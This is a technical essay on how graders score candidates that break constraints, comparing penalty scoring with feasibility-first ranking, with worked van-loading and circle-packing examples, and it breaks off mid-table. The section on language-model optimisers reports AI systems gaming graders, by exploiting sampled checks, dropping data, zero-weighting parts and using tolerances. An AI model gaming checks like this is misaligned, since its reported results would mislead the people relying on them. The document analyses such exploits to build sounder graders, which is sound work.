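# Scoring infeasible candidate solutions: penalty weights versus feasibility-first ranking

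## Candidates, constraints and two ways to score them

Constrained optimisation means finding the best option that meets a set of conditions, such as the most valuable load a van can carry or the cheapest hospital rota that covers every shift. Computers often do this by trial and error. One program, the optimiser, proposes an answer, and another, the grader, scores it. The optimiser uses the scores so far to choose its next proposal. Many proposals break a condition, but the grader still has to score or rank them. It can deduct points for the breach, or it can rank every proposal that breaks a condition below every proposal that meets them all, and these two methods can pick different winners from the same batch.

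A *candidate* is anything the optimiser submits for scoring. The *constraints* are the conditions a candidate should satisfy, and the *objective* is the quantity to maximise or minimise, leaving the constraints aside. A candidate is *feasible* if it satisfies every constraint and *infeasible* otherwise. *Violation* is a number that measures how badly a candidate breaks the constraints, and it is zero for a feasible candidate. Because computer arithmetic rounds, many graders treat violation up to a small *tolerance* as zero.

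Circle packing is a real example. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) studies the version in which N circles of any size are placed in a unit square to maximise the sum of their radii. That sum is the objective. The constraints are that each circle stays inside the square and that no two circles overlap, meaning that the distance between two centres is at least the sum of the two radii. Without these constraints, the objective would have no upper limit, because the circles could keep growing. In many constrained problems, the best objective values likewise belong to infeasible candidates, which is why the constraints are needed.

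The optimiser in Sander's set-up is a language model that submits a whole program. The program has 120 seconds to produce a packing for each N, and a separate checker tests the packing and recomputes the sum of radii. So a candidate can be a solution or a program that outputs one. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe the same arrangement in AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-writing system. A language model writes variants of the better programs, and an evaluator, normally supplied by the user, runs each variant and returns a number.

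Michalewicz, in *A Survey of Constraint Handling Techniques in Evolutionary Computation Methods*, calls the scoring function the only link between the problem and the algorithm. This is a little less true of a language model, whose prompt also describes the problem, but the score still determines which programs survive to the next round.

### The two rules

*Penalty scoring* puts every candidate on one scale. For a quantity to maximise, the formula is

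score(x) = f(x) − w × v(x)

where f is the objective, v is the violation and w is the *penalty weight*, the number of objective points charged per unit of violation. When the objective is a cost to minimise, the penalty goes on with a plus sign. Georgiev and colleagues use a simple instance to explain local search: find a graph on 50 vertices with as many edges as possible and no triangles or four-cycles, scoring each attempt by its edge count less a penalty for any forbidden cycle. Deb (1998), in *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms*, describes penalties as the most popular approach in genetic algorithms, the optimisers that breed new candidates from high-scoring old ones, and puts the popularity down to simplicity. Deb's version of the formula squares each violation and has a separate weight for each constraint. One weight is enough to see how the rule behaves.

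*Feasibility-first ranking* never adds the objective and the violation together. It gives each candidate a pair of numbers:

key(x) = (0, −f(x)) if v(x) = 0, and (1, v(x)) if v(x) > 0

The grader sorts the pairs from low to high by their first entries, then by their second entries to break ties. Every feasible candidate therefore ranks ahead of every infeasible one. Feasible candidates rank by objective, highest first (hence the minus sign), and infeasible ones by violation, smallest first. Michalewicz traces the idea of putting all feasible solutions first to a 1989 suggestion by Richardson and colleagues. The key above follows Deb's later version, which ignores the objective in any comparison involving an infeasible candidate.

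### Four candidates and three rankings

Suppose the van holds 10 units of weight, the objective is the value of the load, and the violation is the number of units over capacity. The optimiser has submitted four loads.

| Candidate | Value | Weight | Violation | Score at penalty weight 2 | Score at penalty weight 4 | Feasibility-first key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 30 | (0, −30) |
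| B | 37 | 12 | 2 | 33 | 29 | (1, 2) |
| C | 31 | 11 | 1 | 29 | 27 | (1, 1) |
| D | 12 | 5 | 0 | 12 | 12 | (0, −12) |

With a penalty weight of 2, B beats the best load that fits by 33 to 30, even though the van can't carry B. B's cargo is worth 37, which is 7 more than the best load that fits, and the penalty for being 2 units overweight is only 4 points. The score of 33 is neither the value of B's cargo nor a value that any load that fits can reach.

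With a penalty weight of 4, the order is A, B, C, D, and the winner is feasible. (A and B tie at a weight of 3.5, the *break-even weight* for that pair.) This weight works for choosing a single winner from this batch, but B and C still score far above D, a feasible but rather empty van. If the optimiser had never found A, B would win again, with 29 points to D's 12. Whether a penalty weight is safe therefore depends partly on which feasible candidates are in the batch, and ranking D above both overweight loads would take a weight far larger than 4.

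Feasibility-first ranking gives A, D, C, B. Without A, the winner is D, a poor load that the haulier can at least send. The method has no weight to tune, but it ranks D above a load that is one unit away from fitting, even though D has less than half the value of any other load in the table.

B's win can be correct. If the limit were an airline's baggage allowance, with a fee of 2 per excess unit, then 33 would be exactly what B is worth and B should win. For engineering design, *Preference-Based Constraint Handling for Multi-Objective Design-Decision Optimisation* (2026) separates negotiable limits, which people may choose to relax for a good enough reason, from hard constraints, which no preference can override. Penalty scoring applies the same formula to both, as if a good enough objective value could always make up for a violation. That is accurate for some constraints and badly wrong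 for others.

### Two kinds of partial credit

An infeasible candidate can earn a better score for two reasons. It can receive *violation credit* for being closer to feasible and *objective credit* for having a good objective value. A lot of confusion about penalties comes from not distinguishing the two.

Changing B's weight and value one at a time shows violation credit and objective credit separately. If B's value stays at 37 and its weight drops from 12 to 11, its penalty score rises by one penalty weight and its feasibility-first key improves from (1, 2) to (1, 1), so both rules give violation credit. If its weight stays at 12 and its value rises from 37 to 60, its penalty score rises by 23 points, enough to win the batch at either penalty weight. Its feasibility-first key stays at (1, 2), so only penalty scoring gives objective credit.

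Feasibility-first ranking doesn't have to give violation credit either. A stricter grader could tie all infeasible candidates for last place. A grader can also rank feasible candidates first and still give infeasible ones objective credit. Powell and Skolnick's 1993 method does this by shifting the scores so that no infeasible candidate beats a feasible one, while comparing infeasible candidates with each other by penalty score.

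Deb tested the effect of that leftover objective credit on a two-variable minimisation problem whose feasible region is a thin crescent covering about 0.7% of the search space. The unconstrained minimum is 0, at a point outside the crescent, and the best feasible value is about 13.59. With a penalty weight of 1, Powell and Skolnick's method found no feasible solution in 11 of 50 runs. In one failed run that Deb traces, the population settled at an infeasible point with an objective of about 0.42, close to the unconstrained optimum. Deb's method, which ranks infeasible candidates by violation alone, found a feasible solution in all 50 runs. This is one small problem with a low penalty weight, and Deb acknowledges that a large enough weight can weaken this effect. But putting feasible candidates first has no effect when the population contains none, and here the objective led the search away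 from the feasible region.

Deb also has a more basic objection to giving infeasible candidates credit for their objective values, which is that a designer has no reason to work out the cost of a beam that nobody can build. Michalewicz is less sure and calls it "somewhat risky" to rule that no infeasible solution can ever be better than a feasible one. An infeasible candidate may lie right beside the best feasible one, and a search may need to pass through infeasible candidates to get from one feasible region to another. For example, a haulier who takes one small box out of C could be left with a much better load than D.

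### What the score is for

Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how the score is used. The most familiar use is to steer a search, where the optimiser uses the *search score* to choose which candidates to keep and build on. In Sander's loop, a new solver replaces the current champion only if its total score across all the target problems is higher. An infeasible candidate that scores well mid-search may waste some computing time or lead to a useful candidate, but the grader can still reject it at the end.

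A score can also serve as a reward for training a model, which is adjusted to make high-reward outputs more likely. In *Beyond Inference-Time Search*, Massoudi, Apaza and colleagues (2026) trained a code-writing model on a variant of the knapsack problem, which is the van problem with extra rules about which items may go together. The part of their reward that measures the objective counts only if there are no violations. This is a *hard gate*. A *soft gate* would count the objective minus a deduction for violations, which is the same as penalty scoring.

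Scoring mistakes last longer in training because the model keeps the habits it learned after the run ends, and violation credit can cause problems here too. *COBALT* (2026), which trains models to write code over several attempts, reports preliminary studies with a reward that rose smoothly with the share of tests passed. The models learned to keep producing partially correct programs. If each failed test counts as a broken constraint, the models were earning violation credit for programs that never satisfied all the constraints.

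Reporting a result also requires an *acceptance test*, which determines whether the final candidate counts as a solution and leaves much less room for partial credit. *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of 180 large optimisation tasks, runs a feasibility checker before it compares objectives. An infeasible answer gets no credit for solution quality, the same as a missing answer or a program that ran out of time.

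A project can use one rule to guide the search and another to decide which solutions count. The solver that Sander's loop started from used penalties internally to push overlapping circles apart, while the checker had a tolerance of zero. In the design paper, violations of hard constraints may also help guide the search, but the final recommendation always comes from the feasible set.

### When a language model writes the code

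This applies to any optimiser, including one that makes random changes. It matters more when a language model writes the optimisation code, because a program can raise its score in ways that a list of numbers can't. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the problem set-up instead of genuine solutions. One such loophole was a checker that tested a condition only at sample points. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used similar systems on computer-systems problems in *Let the Barbarians In*. In a data-transfer task, one generated program cut costs by 90% by leaving out some of the data. In a task about spreading work evenly over the parts of a large model, another program achieved an excellent balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the parts.

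Neither scoring rule would have prevented those grading failures, because nobody had written the relevant constraint into the check. The recorded violation was zero, so the program passed as feasible. The choice of rule matters for violations that the grader does detect, where a low penalty weight can let a candidate gain more from a violation than it loses. *SpecBench* (2026) labels a code change as reward hacking when it improves the public metric without improving the private one. B fits that description at penalty weight 2, since it raises the top score from 30 to 33 without improving the best load that the van can carry.

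*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That would help with deliberate cheating, but it seems to help less when a loop collects a hundred honest attempts, some of them buggy, and keeps whichever scores highest. For example, a bug that overloads the van by two units produces B, and at penalty weight 2 the loop keeps B.

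People who build these systems disagree about how to score infeasible candidates. In Google Cloud's AlphaEvolve guide, *Quantify the optimization target* recommends a hard gate, which gives any infeasible candidate a failure score however well it performs otherwise. Another page in the guide, *Evaluator implementation patterns*, recommends soft penalties even for hard constraints, so a program that passes four out of five tests gets 0.8. Cheng and colleagues, who had watched programs exploit their graders, also prefer reducing an invalid program's score to giving it zero, because a failed program may contain useful logic.

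The two Google pages disagree less than they seem to. The warning about fast or cheap infeasible programs concerns credit for the objective, while the 0.8 is credit based on the size of the violation. A grader can give the second kind without the first by scoring infeasible programs on violation alone and keeping them all below the feasible ones. The pages still disagree about near misses. A flat failure score gives the optimiser no signal for improving an infeasible program, but with a score of 0.8 it may stop there, as the models in *COBALT* did.

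## Measuring how badly a candidate breaks the constraints

Both scoring rules need a number for the violation. With the van this was easy, because weight was the only constraint. Most graders have several constraints in different units, and when the candidates are programs, some crash before they output anything to measure. Whoever writes the grader has to turn all this into one number and decide how small that number must be to count as zero.

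### Counting, measuring and repairing

Coello Coello (2002), in *Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms*, lists three ways to penalise an infeasible candidate: give every infeasible candidate the same penalty, base the penalty on the amount of violation, or base it on the effort of repairing the candidate. Many graders instead count the broken constraints, which is slightly more informative than using the same penalty for all.

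Counting violated constraints is easy, particularly when the constraints are a test suite and each test passes or fails. But a count can take only a few values. The van has one constraint, so a load 1 unit over capacity and a load 500 units over both have a count of 1. If the optimiser takes boxes out of the heavier load, the count stays at 1 until the load fits. If the grader measures the excess weight instead, every box removed improves the score.

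Richardson, Palmer and colleagues (1989), in *Some Guidelines for Genetic Algorithms with Penalty Functions*, concluded that penalties based on distance from feasibility perform better than penalties based only on the number of broken constraints. They also warned that a penalty based only on the count is unlikely to produce any solution when a problem has few constraints and few feasible solutions. With few constraints, the count hardly ever changes, and with few feasible solutions, the optimiser can't rely on finding one by chance.

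Coello Coello describes a search that got stuck in this way. Kuri Morales had scored infeasible candidates only by how many constraints they satisfied. On one test function, the first generation contained no feasible candidate and the scores were all nearly equal, so Kuri Morales had to run a second genetic algorithm to produce a starting population. The same method solved several other difficult problems. It probably works better with many constraints, where the count has more room to improve.

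The amount of violation and the effort needed to repair it can also rank candidates differently. Suppose one load is 1 unit over capacity and its lightest box weighs 5 units, while another is 2 units over and contains a 2-unit box. The first has the smaller violation, but the haulier must unload 5 units to fix it and only 2 to fix the second. Repair effort is a better guide to what a candidate could become, but working out which boxes to remove at the least loss of value is the original packing problem again, so graders usually use the amount.

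Georgiev and colleagues measured the amount of violation in their work on kissing numbers, the largest numbers of unit spheres that can touch a central unit sphere without overlapping. They fixed the number of spheres and summed a penalty of 2 − d over every pair whose centres were a distance d < 2 apart. There was no separate objective, so this sum was the whole score. A count of overlapping pairs would not have improved when two spheres moved further apart unless they stopped overlapping. AlphaEvolve raised the best known number in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593.

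### Putting several constraints into one number

Suppose a van has a weight limit of 1,000 kilograms and a volume limit of 10,000 litres. One load is 50 kilograms too heavy and another is 200 litres too large. If the grader adds up the raw numbers, the violations are 50 and 200, so the heavy load looks better. Measuring volume in cubic metres instead changes the second violation to 0.2, and the large load looks better. Dividing each excess by its limit gives the same result in any units: the first load is 5% over and the second is 2% over.

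Dividing by the limit doesn't work when the limit is zero, as it is for the overlap between two circles. The grader then has to divide by some other typical size, such as the average radius. Equal percentages may not be equally serious either. Being 2% over the weight limit might mean a fine, while being 2% over the volume limit might mean the doors won't shut.

The grader also has to replace any negative excess with zero before adding. Otherwise a load that is 5% over the weight limit and 5% under the volume limit has a total of zero, and the grader marks it as feasible.

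After scaling, the violations can still be combined in several ways. Here are two loads for a van that also has a limit on driving hours.

| Load | Weight | Volume | Hours | Constraints broken | Sum | Sum of squares | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 2% over | 2% over | 2% over | 3 | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| F | 5% over | within limit | within limit | 1 | 5 | 25 | 5 |

F is better by count and by sum, while E is better by sum of squares and by maximum. Squaring makes large violations dominate, so the sum of squares tends to give the same ranking as the maximum.

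The plain sum usually guides a search better than the maximum. If the optimiser brings E's driving hours within the limit, E's sum falls from 6 to 4 but its maximum stays at 2. The difference grows with the number of constraints. A packing of 26 circles in a square has 325 pairs that mustn't overlap and 104 distances to walls, and the maximum measures only the worst violation among those 429 constraints.

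The maximum is better for deciding whether a candidate is feasible, because comparing it with the tolerance tests every constraint separately. If the grader compares the average with the tolerance, 428 satisfied constraints can bring the average within tolerance despite one bad overlap. A grader can set the violation to zero if the maximum is within tolerance, and otherwise rank by the sum.

### Programs that leave nothing to measure

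In *SpecEvo*, Ha, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified the rejected programs from a run in which language models wrote code to pack 21 circles into a rectangle of fixed perimeter. The most common reason for rejection was overlapping circles, followed by output of the wrong shape. The evaluator expected 21 rows of three numbers, and fallback branches in the code often returned something else. Less common reasons were undefined names, timeouts and code that didn't parse, in a few cases because it contained a typographic minus sign copied from prose.

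Of these failures, only overlaps have a natural measure of size. Even a timeout lacks one, because once the grader kills a program, there is no record of how much longer it needed.

In feasibility-first ranking, the simplest solution is to put every program that has no measurable output in a third level below the existing two, with the key (2, 0). Under penalty scoring, if every crash scores 0 and a badly overlapping packing scores −4 after its penalty, the crash ranks above the packing. The failure score therefore has to be lower than any score that a measured candidate can receive, which may require capping the penalty.

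How harshly to penalise timeouts may depend on the model that writes the programs. Ha and colleagues also looked at logs from a system that used a strong model and a lightweight one. Nearly all the timeouts came from the strong model, which wrote longer programs with compute-heavy global optimisers, while most of the shape and indexing errors came from the lightweight model. A harsh rule for timeouts would therefore mainly penalise the more ambitious programs.

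A failure shouldn't count as zero violation, but it's easy to let this happen by accident. If a program times out on 5 of 35 test instances and the grader averages the violation over only the 30 that finished, the timeouts don't affect the score.

Missing numbers cause a similar problem. In most programming languages, any greater-than or less-than comparison with "not a number" (NaN) is false, so a grader that rejects a candidate only if its violation exceeds the tolerance will accept one whose violation is NaN. The circle-packing checker in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) first checks that no circle is outside the square, then that every circle is inside it. A circle with a NaN radius passes the first test but fails the second.

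Beck and colleagues had a language model repeatedly edit the best program found so far. On one task, where the programs output a set of integers, some programs exploited the grader, so they added checks on types and values. One check rejects integers so large that 64-bit arithmetic could overflow.

### Tolerance

Some constraints require two quantities to be exactly equal, and computer arithmetic rarely manages that. In standard double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004. Coello Coello gives the usual remedy, which is to replace h(x) = 0 with

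|h(x)| − ε ≤ 0

where ε is the tolerance. Inequalities can need one too, since rounding can make two circles that just touch appear to overlap.

Graders often have a large tolerance, which rounding alone rarely justifies. Beck and colleagues also worked on Erdős' minimum-overlap problem, which asks for a function that overlaps as little as possible with shifted copies of its complement. Their prompt requires the function's integral to be exactly 1, but their checker accepts anything within about 0.001 of 1. Their best objective value beats AlphaEvolve's by about 0.000025. The tolerance may have produced this improvement, but the score alone can't show whether it did, because an error in the integral isn't the same as a gain in the objective. Dividing the function by its integral and scoring it again would answer the question, as long as its values stay between 0 and 1.

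A tolerance can also make a constraint stricter. Georgiev and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on the block-stacking problem, where the goal is to make a stack of blocks lean as far as possible over the edge of a table. Their grader rejects a stack unless its centre of mass is on the safe side of the edge by more than the tolerance, but it lets the blocks higher up overshoot by up to the tolerance. AlphaEvolve's program moved every block back by twice the tolerance, which made the stack safely feasible with a tiny loss of overhang. If the tolerance is larger than the rounding error, rounding can't make a strict check like the first one accept an infeasible candidate.

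Exact arithmetic is another option. For a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast floating-point checker, which they call leaky, with a slower one that used exact fractions. In the kissing-number work, they accepted a small violation because they could prove that once the total overlap was below roughly 10⁻²⁰, a nearby arrangement had no overlap.

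### Twenty-six circles in a square

Packing 26 circles has become a standard test for program-writing optimisers, but graders use different tolerances, which the packing papers call slack. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart of AlphaEvolve, allows an error of 10⁻⁶ in each constraint, while AlphaEvolve allows no overlap. *ThetaEvolve* treats these as separate tasks. Beck and colleagues used a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰ in their published checker and zero for their record.

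These numbers look too small to matter, but it's possible to calculate how much they can add to the sum of the radii. Suppose every check allows an error of s. Take any packing that passes and shrink each radius by s/2. Two circles that overlapped by s now only touch, and a circle that stuck out of the square by s now sticks out by s/2. The shrunken circles are therefore an exact packing of a slightly larger square, with side 1 + s. The best possible sum for that square is 1 + s times the best for the unit square, which is about 2.636. Putting back the s/2 for each of the 26 circles adds 13s, so the most that the tolerance can add is

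2.636s + 13s ≈ 15.6s

An optimiser can reach this limit by doing the steps in reverse: scale up the best exact packing, then inflate every circle.

| Tolerance in each constraint | Most it can add to the sum of radii |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0000156 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00000000156 |
| 0 | 0 |

A tolerance of 10⁻⁶ could add about 0.000015 to a packing's score, which matters only when the results being compared are close. AlphaEvolve's packing scored 2.63586276, and the best later ones score about 2.63598308. That gap of 0.00012 is roughly eight times what the tolerance could add, so the tolerance can't explain the improvement. But *ThetaEvolve*'s best exact result and Beck and colleagues' record differ by only 0.0000000075, about 1/2,000 of what the tolerance could add.

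*ShinkaEvolve* (2025) shows how a tolerance can change which of two solutions ranks higher. Its main run used OpenEvolve's checker and reached a sum of radii of 2.635983099, above Beck and colleagues' exact record of 2.635983085. To make the packing pass AlphaEvolve's exact check, the team shrank each radius by 10⁻⁸, which lowered the sum to 2.635982839, below the record. The original packing had hardly used the tolerance, since its lead over the record was about a thousandth of what the tolerance could have added.

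It may still be useful to search with a tolerance and remove it afterwards. When *ShinkaEvolve* used the exact check from the start, it needed more samples and reached only 2.635977709. In Beck and colleagues' experiments, the run without a tolerance scored slightly higher. It reached 2.63598308492, while programs evolved with a tolerance generally ended at 2.63598308489 after 10⁻¹² was cut from each radius. Cutting that much from 26 radii lowers the score by 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹, which accounts for the whole loss of 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹, so the search itself was no worse. Beck and colleagues tried only whole powers of ten, and a finer cut might have lost less. The gap in *ShinkaEvolve* is much larger, but it comes from comparing two runs and could be partly due to chance.

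Beck and colleagues also checked two higher scores, from systems called Hyra and Evölther, that had appeared online without a description of the method. Both packings failed the strict check. After the same kind of trimming, Hyra's score fell to 2.63598306911, below Beck and colleagues' record of 2.6359830849176040, while Evölther's came to 2.6359830849176054, slightly above it. Beck and colleagues warn that at this level the order of operations can decide whether a packing is valid. Evölther's lead is about three times the smallest step that double precision can represent at that size, and adding the radii in another order could change the total by as much, so it makes more sense to call the two results a tie.

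*EvoDuet* (2026) reports 2.635983084918461, which is higher than both by less than 10⁻¹². Its program shrinks the radii until every constraint holds strictly, so the packing may well be exact. But a tolerance of 10⁻¹³ would be enough to produce the lead, so the ranking means little until all three packings have gone through the same strict check.

The tolerance affects the last few digits of very good packings, but it seems to matter much less for ordinary rejected candidates. In the run that Ha and colleagues examined, a packing got no score even if its violation was only one part in a thousand. They found that the overlapping packings were "not near misses", and a looser tolerance would have accepted almost none of them. The programs had enlarged the circles or rescaled a finished layout and then returned it without checking the distances again. This evidence comes from one run on a related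 task, though overlaps were also the most common failure under the other ways of assigning models that they compared.

An optimiser that can see the tolerance can also learn to exploit it. One of the models in *SpecEvo* writes advice for the others, and by the end of the run its first instruction was to keep the distance between centres at least equal to the sum of the radii minus the tolerance. Beck and colleagues include the checker's code in every program their model edits, so that model can read the tolerance too. It's safer to assume the optimiser will use the whole tolerance. For 26 circles, that means choosing s so that 15.6s is smaller than the smallest improvement worth reporting. A similar calculation is often possible for other problems.

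### Constraints checked only at sample points

Some constraints apply at infinitely many points. For example, a problem might require a function to be at least zero everywhere on an interval. If the grader checks only a grid of points, a function that is negative between them can still pass. AlphaEvolve found this loophole in the work of Georgiev and colleagues.

Suppose the grader checks that f(x) ≥ 0 at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the candidate is

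f(x) = 0.1 − sin²(10πx)

At every grid point the sine is zero and f is 0.1, so the function passes. Halfway between grid points f is −0.9, so the true violation is 0.9, but the recorded violation is zero. If dipping below zero between grid points improves the objective, functions that do so score higher and the optimiser builds on them, so such a function can arise without anyone designing it.

Sampling can distort the objective in the same way. In the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried, AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the grader estimated integrals numerically. Every time, AlphaEvolve eventually produced a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and got an impossibly high score.

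As with the other loopholes, neither scoring rule helps when the recorded violation is zero. Even a penalty weight of a million deducts nothing, so the check itself has to be fixed.

A finer grid shrinks the gaps but doesn't remove them. For a problem about polynomials on the unit circle, Georgiev and colleagues used a moderate grid during the search and a finer one for the finished results. For the integration problem, they say they would now allow only bounded step functions with fixed step sizes. This is a stronger fix because a step function is constant on each piece, so one check per piece covers the whole interval, and the grader can compute the integral exactly, as a sum.

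If the candidates have to be smooth functions, a limit on their slope can be used to rule out violations between grid points. Suppose the slope is never steeper than L and the grid points are a distance h apart. Every point is within h/2 of a grid point, so f can't be more than Lh/2 below its value at the nearest one. The grader can therefore require f to be at least Lh/2 at every grid point, instead of at least zero. The example above has a slope of up to 31.4 and a grid spacing of 0.1, so it would need a value of at least 1.57 at each grid point, but its value there is 0.1. Some functions that are never negative would also fail this test, and the grid has to be finer wherever a function comes close to zero.

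## Choosing a penalty weight

The penalty weight is the number of points a candidate loses per unit of constraint violation. At a weight of 2, each unit over the van's capacity subtracts 2 points, so overloading raises the score whenever the extra cargo adds more than 2 points per unit. With any objective, an optimiser that keeps the highest scores will break a constraint whenever this improves the objective by more than the weight per unit of violation.

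If exceeding a limit has a real price, such as an airline's baggage fee, the weight should equal that price. A hard limit has no such price, so the weight must be high enough that no candidate that breaks the limit scores better than the best one that meets it. The minimum weight for this depends on the candidates, and going far above it can make the search worse.

### The break-even weight

An infeasible candidate x and a feasible candidate y have the same penalty score when f(x) − w × v(x) = f(y). Solving for w gives their break-even weight:

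w = (f(x) − f(y)) / v(x)

The break-even weight between an infeasible candidate and a feasible one is the infeasible candidate's advantage in objective value divided by its violation. Below this weight the infeasible candidate scores higher, and above it the feasible one does. For B and A it is (37 − 30) / 2 = 3.5. Two infeasible candidates can also have a break-even weight, with the difference between their violations as the divisor. For B and C it is (37 − 31) / (2 − 1) = 6. Runarsson and Yao (2000) call the break-even weight the critical penalty coefficient in *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*.

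The ranking of the four van loads changes each time the penalty weight passes a break-even weight, which happens at 1, 3.5, 6, 12.5 and 19.

| Penalty weight | Ranking | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | B, C, A, D | |
| 1 to 3.5 | B, A, C, D | A passes C |
| 3.5 to 6 | A, B, C, D | A passes B |
| 6 to 12.5 | A, C, B, D | C passes B |
| 12.5 to 19 | A, C, D, B | D passes B |
| Above 19 | A, D, C, B | D passes C |

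The winner is feasible at any penalty weight above 3.5, but the whole ranking matches feasibility-first ranking only above 19. The penalty weight must exceed 19 to rank D above C because C is worth 19 points more and is only one unit overweight.

Without A in the batch, an overweight load would win unless the penalty weight exceeded 19. So the penalty weight needed for a feasible candidate to win is often highest early in a run, when the feasible candidates are poor. Runarsson and Yao likewise note that the range of penalty weights that affects the ranking can change from one generation to the next.

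Once the penalty weight exceeds the largest break-even weight in a batch, raising it further doesn't change the ranking. Si, Lan and colleagues (2014) give an example with six candidates in *Penalty parameter of the penalty function method*. Any weight above 2 ranks the feasible candidates first, and any weight above 4 also ranks the infeasible ones in order of violation, so weights of 6 and 1,000 give identical rankings.

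### A weight that is high enough for every candidate

Whoever writes the grader usually has to choose the weight before seeing the candidates. If there are only finitely many possible candidates, some finite weight always puts every feasible one ahead of every infeasible one. It is enough to go above

largest objective gain / smallest nonzero violation

where the gain is the amount by which an infeasible candidate's objective beats a feasible one's. *A Quantum Constraint Generation Framework for Binary Linear Programs* (2025) derives this bound for problems made up of yes-or-no choices, with squared violations. In the van batch, the largest gain is 25 (B over D) and the smallest violation is 1 (C), so the bound is 25. The true threshold is 19. The bound is too high because its two numbers come from different candidates.

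If only the winner has to be feasible, one known feasible candidate and an upper bound on the objective are enough to find a safe penalty weight, as Alessandroni, Ramos-Calderer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scalable Determination of Penalization Weights for Constrained Optimizations on Approximate Solvers*. Suppose all the boxes together are worth 90 and the haulier already has a feasible load A, worth 30, so no load can be worth over 60 more than A. If the boxes have whole-number weights, the smallest violation is 1, and no overweight load can beat A when the penalty weight is above 60. If the boxes are weighed in tenths of a unit, the smallest violation is 0.1, and the penalty weight has to be above 600.

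Sometimes no finite weight is enough. Suppose the van carries sand, which the haulier can load in any amount, and a customer pays a bonus of 5 for any delivery of more than 10 units. A load of 10.001 units earns the bonus with a violation of 0.001, so its break-even weight is at least 5,000. For a load of 10.000001 units, it is at least 5 million. Whatever the weight, the bonus exceeds the penalty if the violation is small enough. *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (2018) gives the general condition that a finite weight is enough only if the ratio of gain to violation has an upper limit. In the sand example, the haulier's grader could add a fixed penalty of more than 5 points for any violation, on top of the penalty per unit.

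### Linear and squared penalties

Sand without the bonus would cause no trouble, because a tiny violation would bring only a tiny gain. For smooth problems like this, the theory of exact penalties gives the minimum weight needed. A penalty is *exact* if, at some finite weight, the best-scoring candidate solves the constrained problem.

The threshold comes from the *Lagrange multiplier* of each constraint, which is the rate at which the best possible objective improves as the constraint loosens. This rate is the break-even penalty weight for a very small violation. If one more kilogram of capacity would let the van carry sand worth 3 more points, the multiplier is 3 points per kilogram.

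The textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* states a theorem for the penalty score f plus w times the sum of the violations. It applies to a solution that is strictly better than every other feasible point near it and satisfies the standard first-order conditions, which means that the constraints have Lagrange multipliers there. Such a solution is also a local minimum of the penalty score for every w above the largest absolute value of the multipliers.

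For example, the minimum of x² subject to x ≥ 1 is 1, at x = 1. If the lower bound drops to 1 − t, the minimum falls by 2t − t², to (1 − t)². That is a reduction of 2 − t per unit of violation, which approaches 2 as t shrinks, so the multiplier is 2.

With a linear penalty, the score for x below 1 is x² + w(1 − x). Its slope is 2x − w, so if w is less than 2, the minimum is at x = w/2, which is infeasible. If w is 2 or more, the minimum is at exactly x = 1.

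With a squared penalty, the score is x² + w(1 − x)², and setting its slope to zero gives

x = w / (1 + w)

This is below 1 for every finite weight.

| Penalty weight | Best x with a linear penalty | Best x with a squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.990 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.999999 |

Squaring almost removes the penalty for small violations. At a weight of 100, a violation of 0.001 adds a penalty of only 0.0001 but improves the objective by about 0.002. The ratio of gain to squared violation has no upper limit near x = 1, which is the same problem the sand bonus has. Getting the violation within a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ requires a weight of about a million.

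*Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* proves that any smooth penalty of this form has this defect in general. An exact penalty needs a kink at the boundary, which the linear penalty has. The kink is a problem for methods that follow slopes, but an optimiser that only compares scores doesn't calculate slopes. There is therefore little reason to square the violations in a grader for that kind of optimiser, although the version in Deb's paper squares them.

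Squared penalties also appear in programs that language models write. A program that packs circles by minimising a squared overlap penalty will usually finish with slightly overlapping circles, whatever the penalty weight. If the checker has no tolerance, the program has to shrink the circles before returning them.

When candidates are whole numbers, squaring is less of a problem. The smallest violation of the van's limit is 1, and 1 squared is 1, so a finite weight works with or without squaring.

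The linear penalty has a weakness too, because the theorem covers only points near the solution. A simplified version of an example in the same chapter minimises −5x² subject to x = 1. The multiplier has magnitude 10, so a linear weight of 20 is enough near x = 1, where the solution scores −5 and neighbouring points score worse. But x = 4 scores −80 + 60 = −20, which is better than the solution. For the solution to beat a point x above 1, the weight must exceed 5(x + 1). This threshold grows without limit, so no linear weight works unless x has a maximum. If x must lie between −4 and 4, any weight above 25 is enough. A squared penalty with a weight of 20 puts the minimum at x = 1.33, which is close to the solution but infeasible.

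This can't happen in convex problems, which have no separate valleys. For those problems, *Exactness of the absolute value exact penalty function method for optimization problems* (Antczak, 2021) proves that the constrained problem and the linear penalty have the same solutions once the weight exceeds the largest multiplier, provided the feasible region is bounded and the constraints meet a technical condition. Optimisers that write programs mostly work on non-convex problems, and a language model can jump a long way in one edit, so the multiplier is only a lower limit on the weight for these optimisers.

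### Several constraints

With several constraints, the optimiser gains most by breaking the one where the extra value most exceeds the penalty. Suppose the van has limits on weight, volume and driving hours, and the grader measures each violation as a percentage of the limit. The second column below shows how much extra value the haulier gets from going 1% over each limit.

| Constraint | Gain from 1% over | Net gain if every weight is 5 | Separate weight | Net gain with separate weights |
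|---|---|---|---|---|
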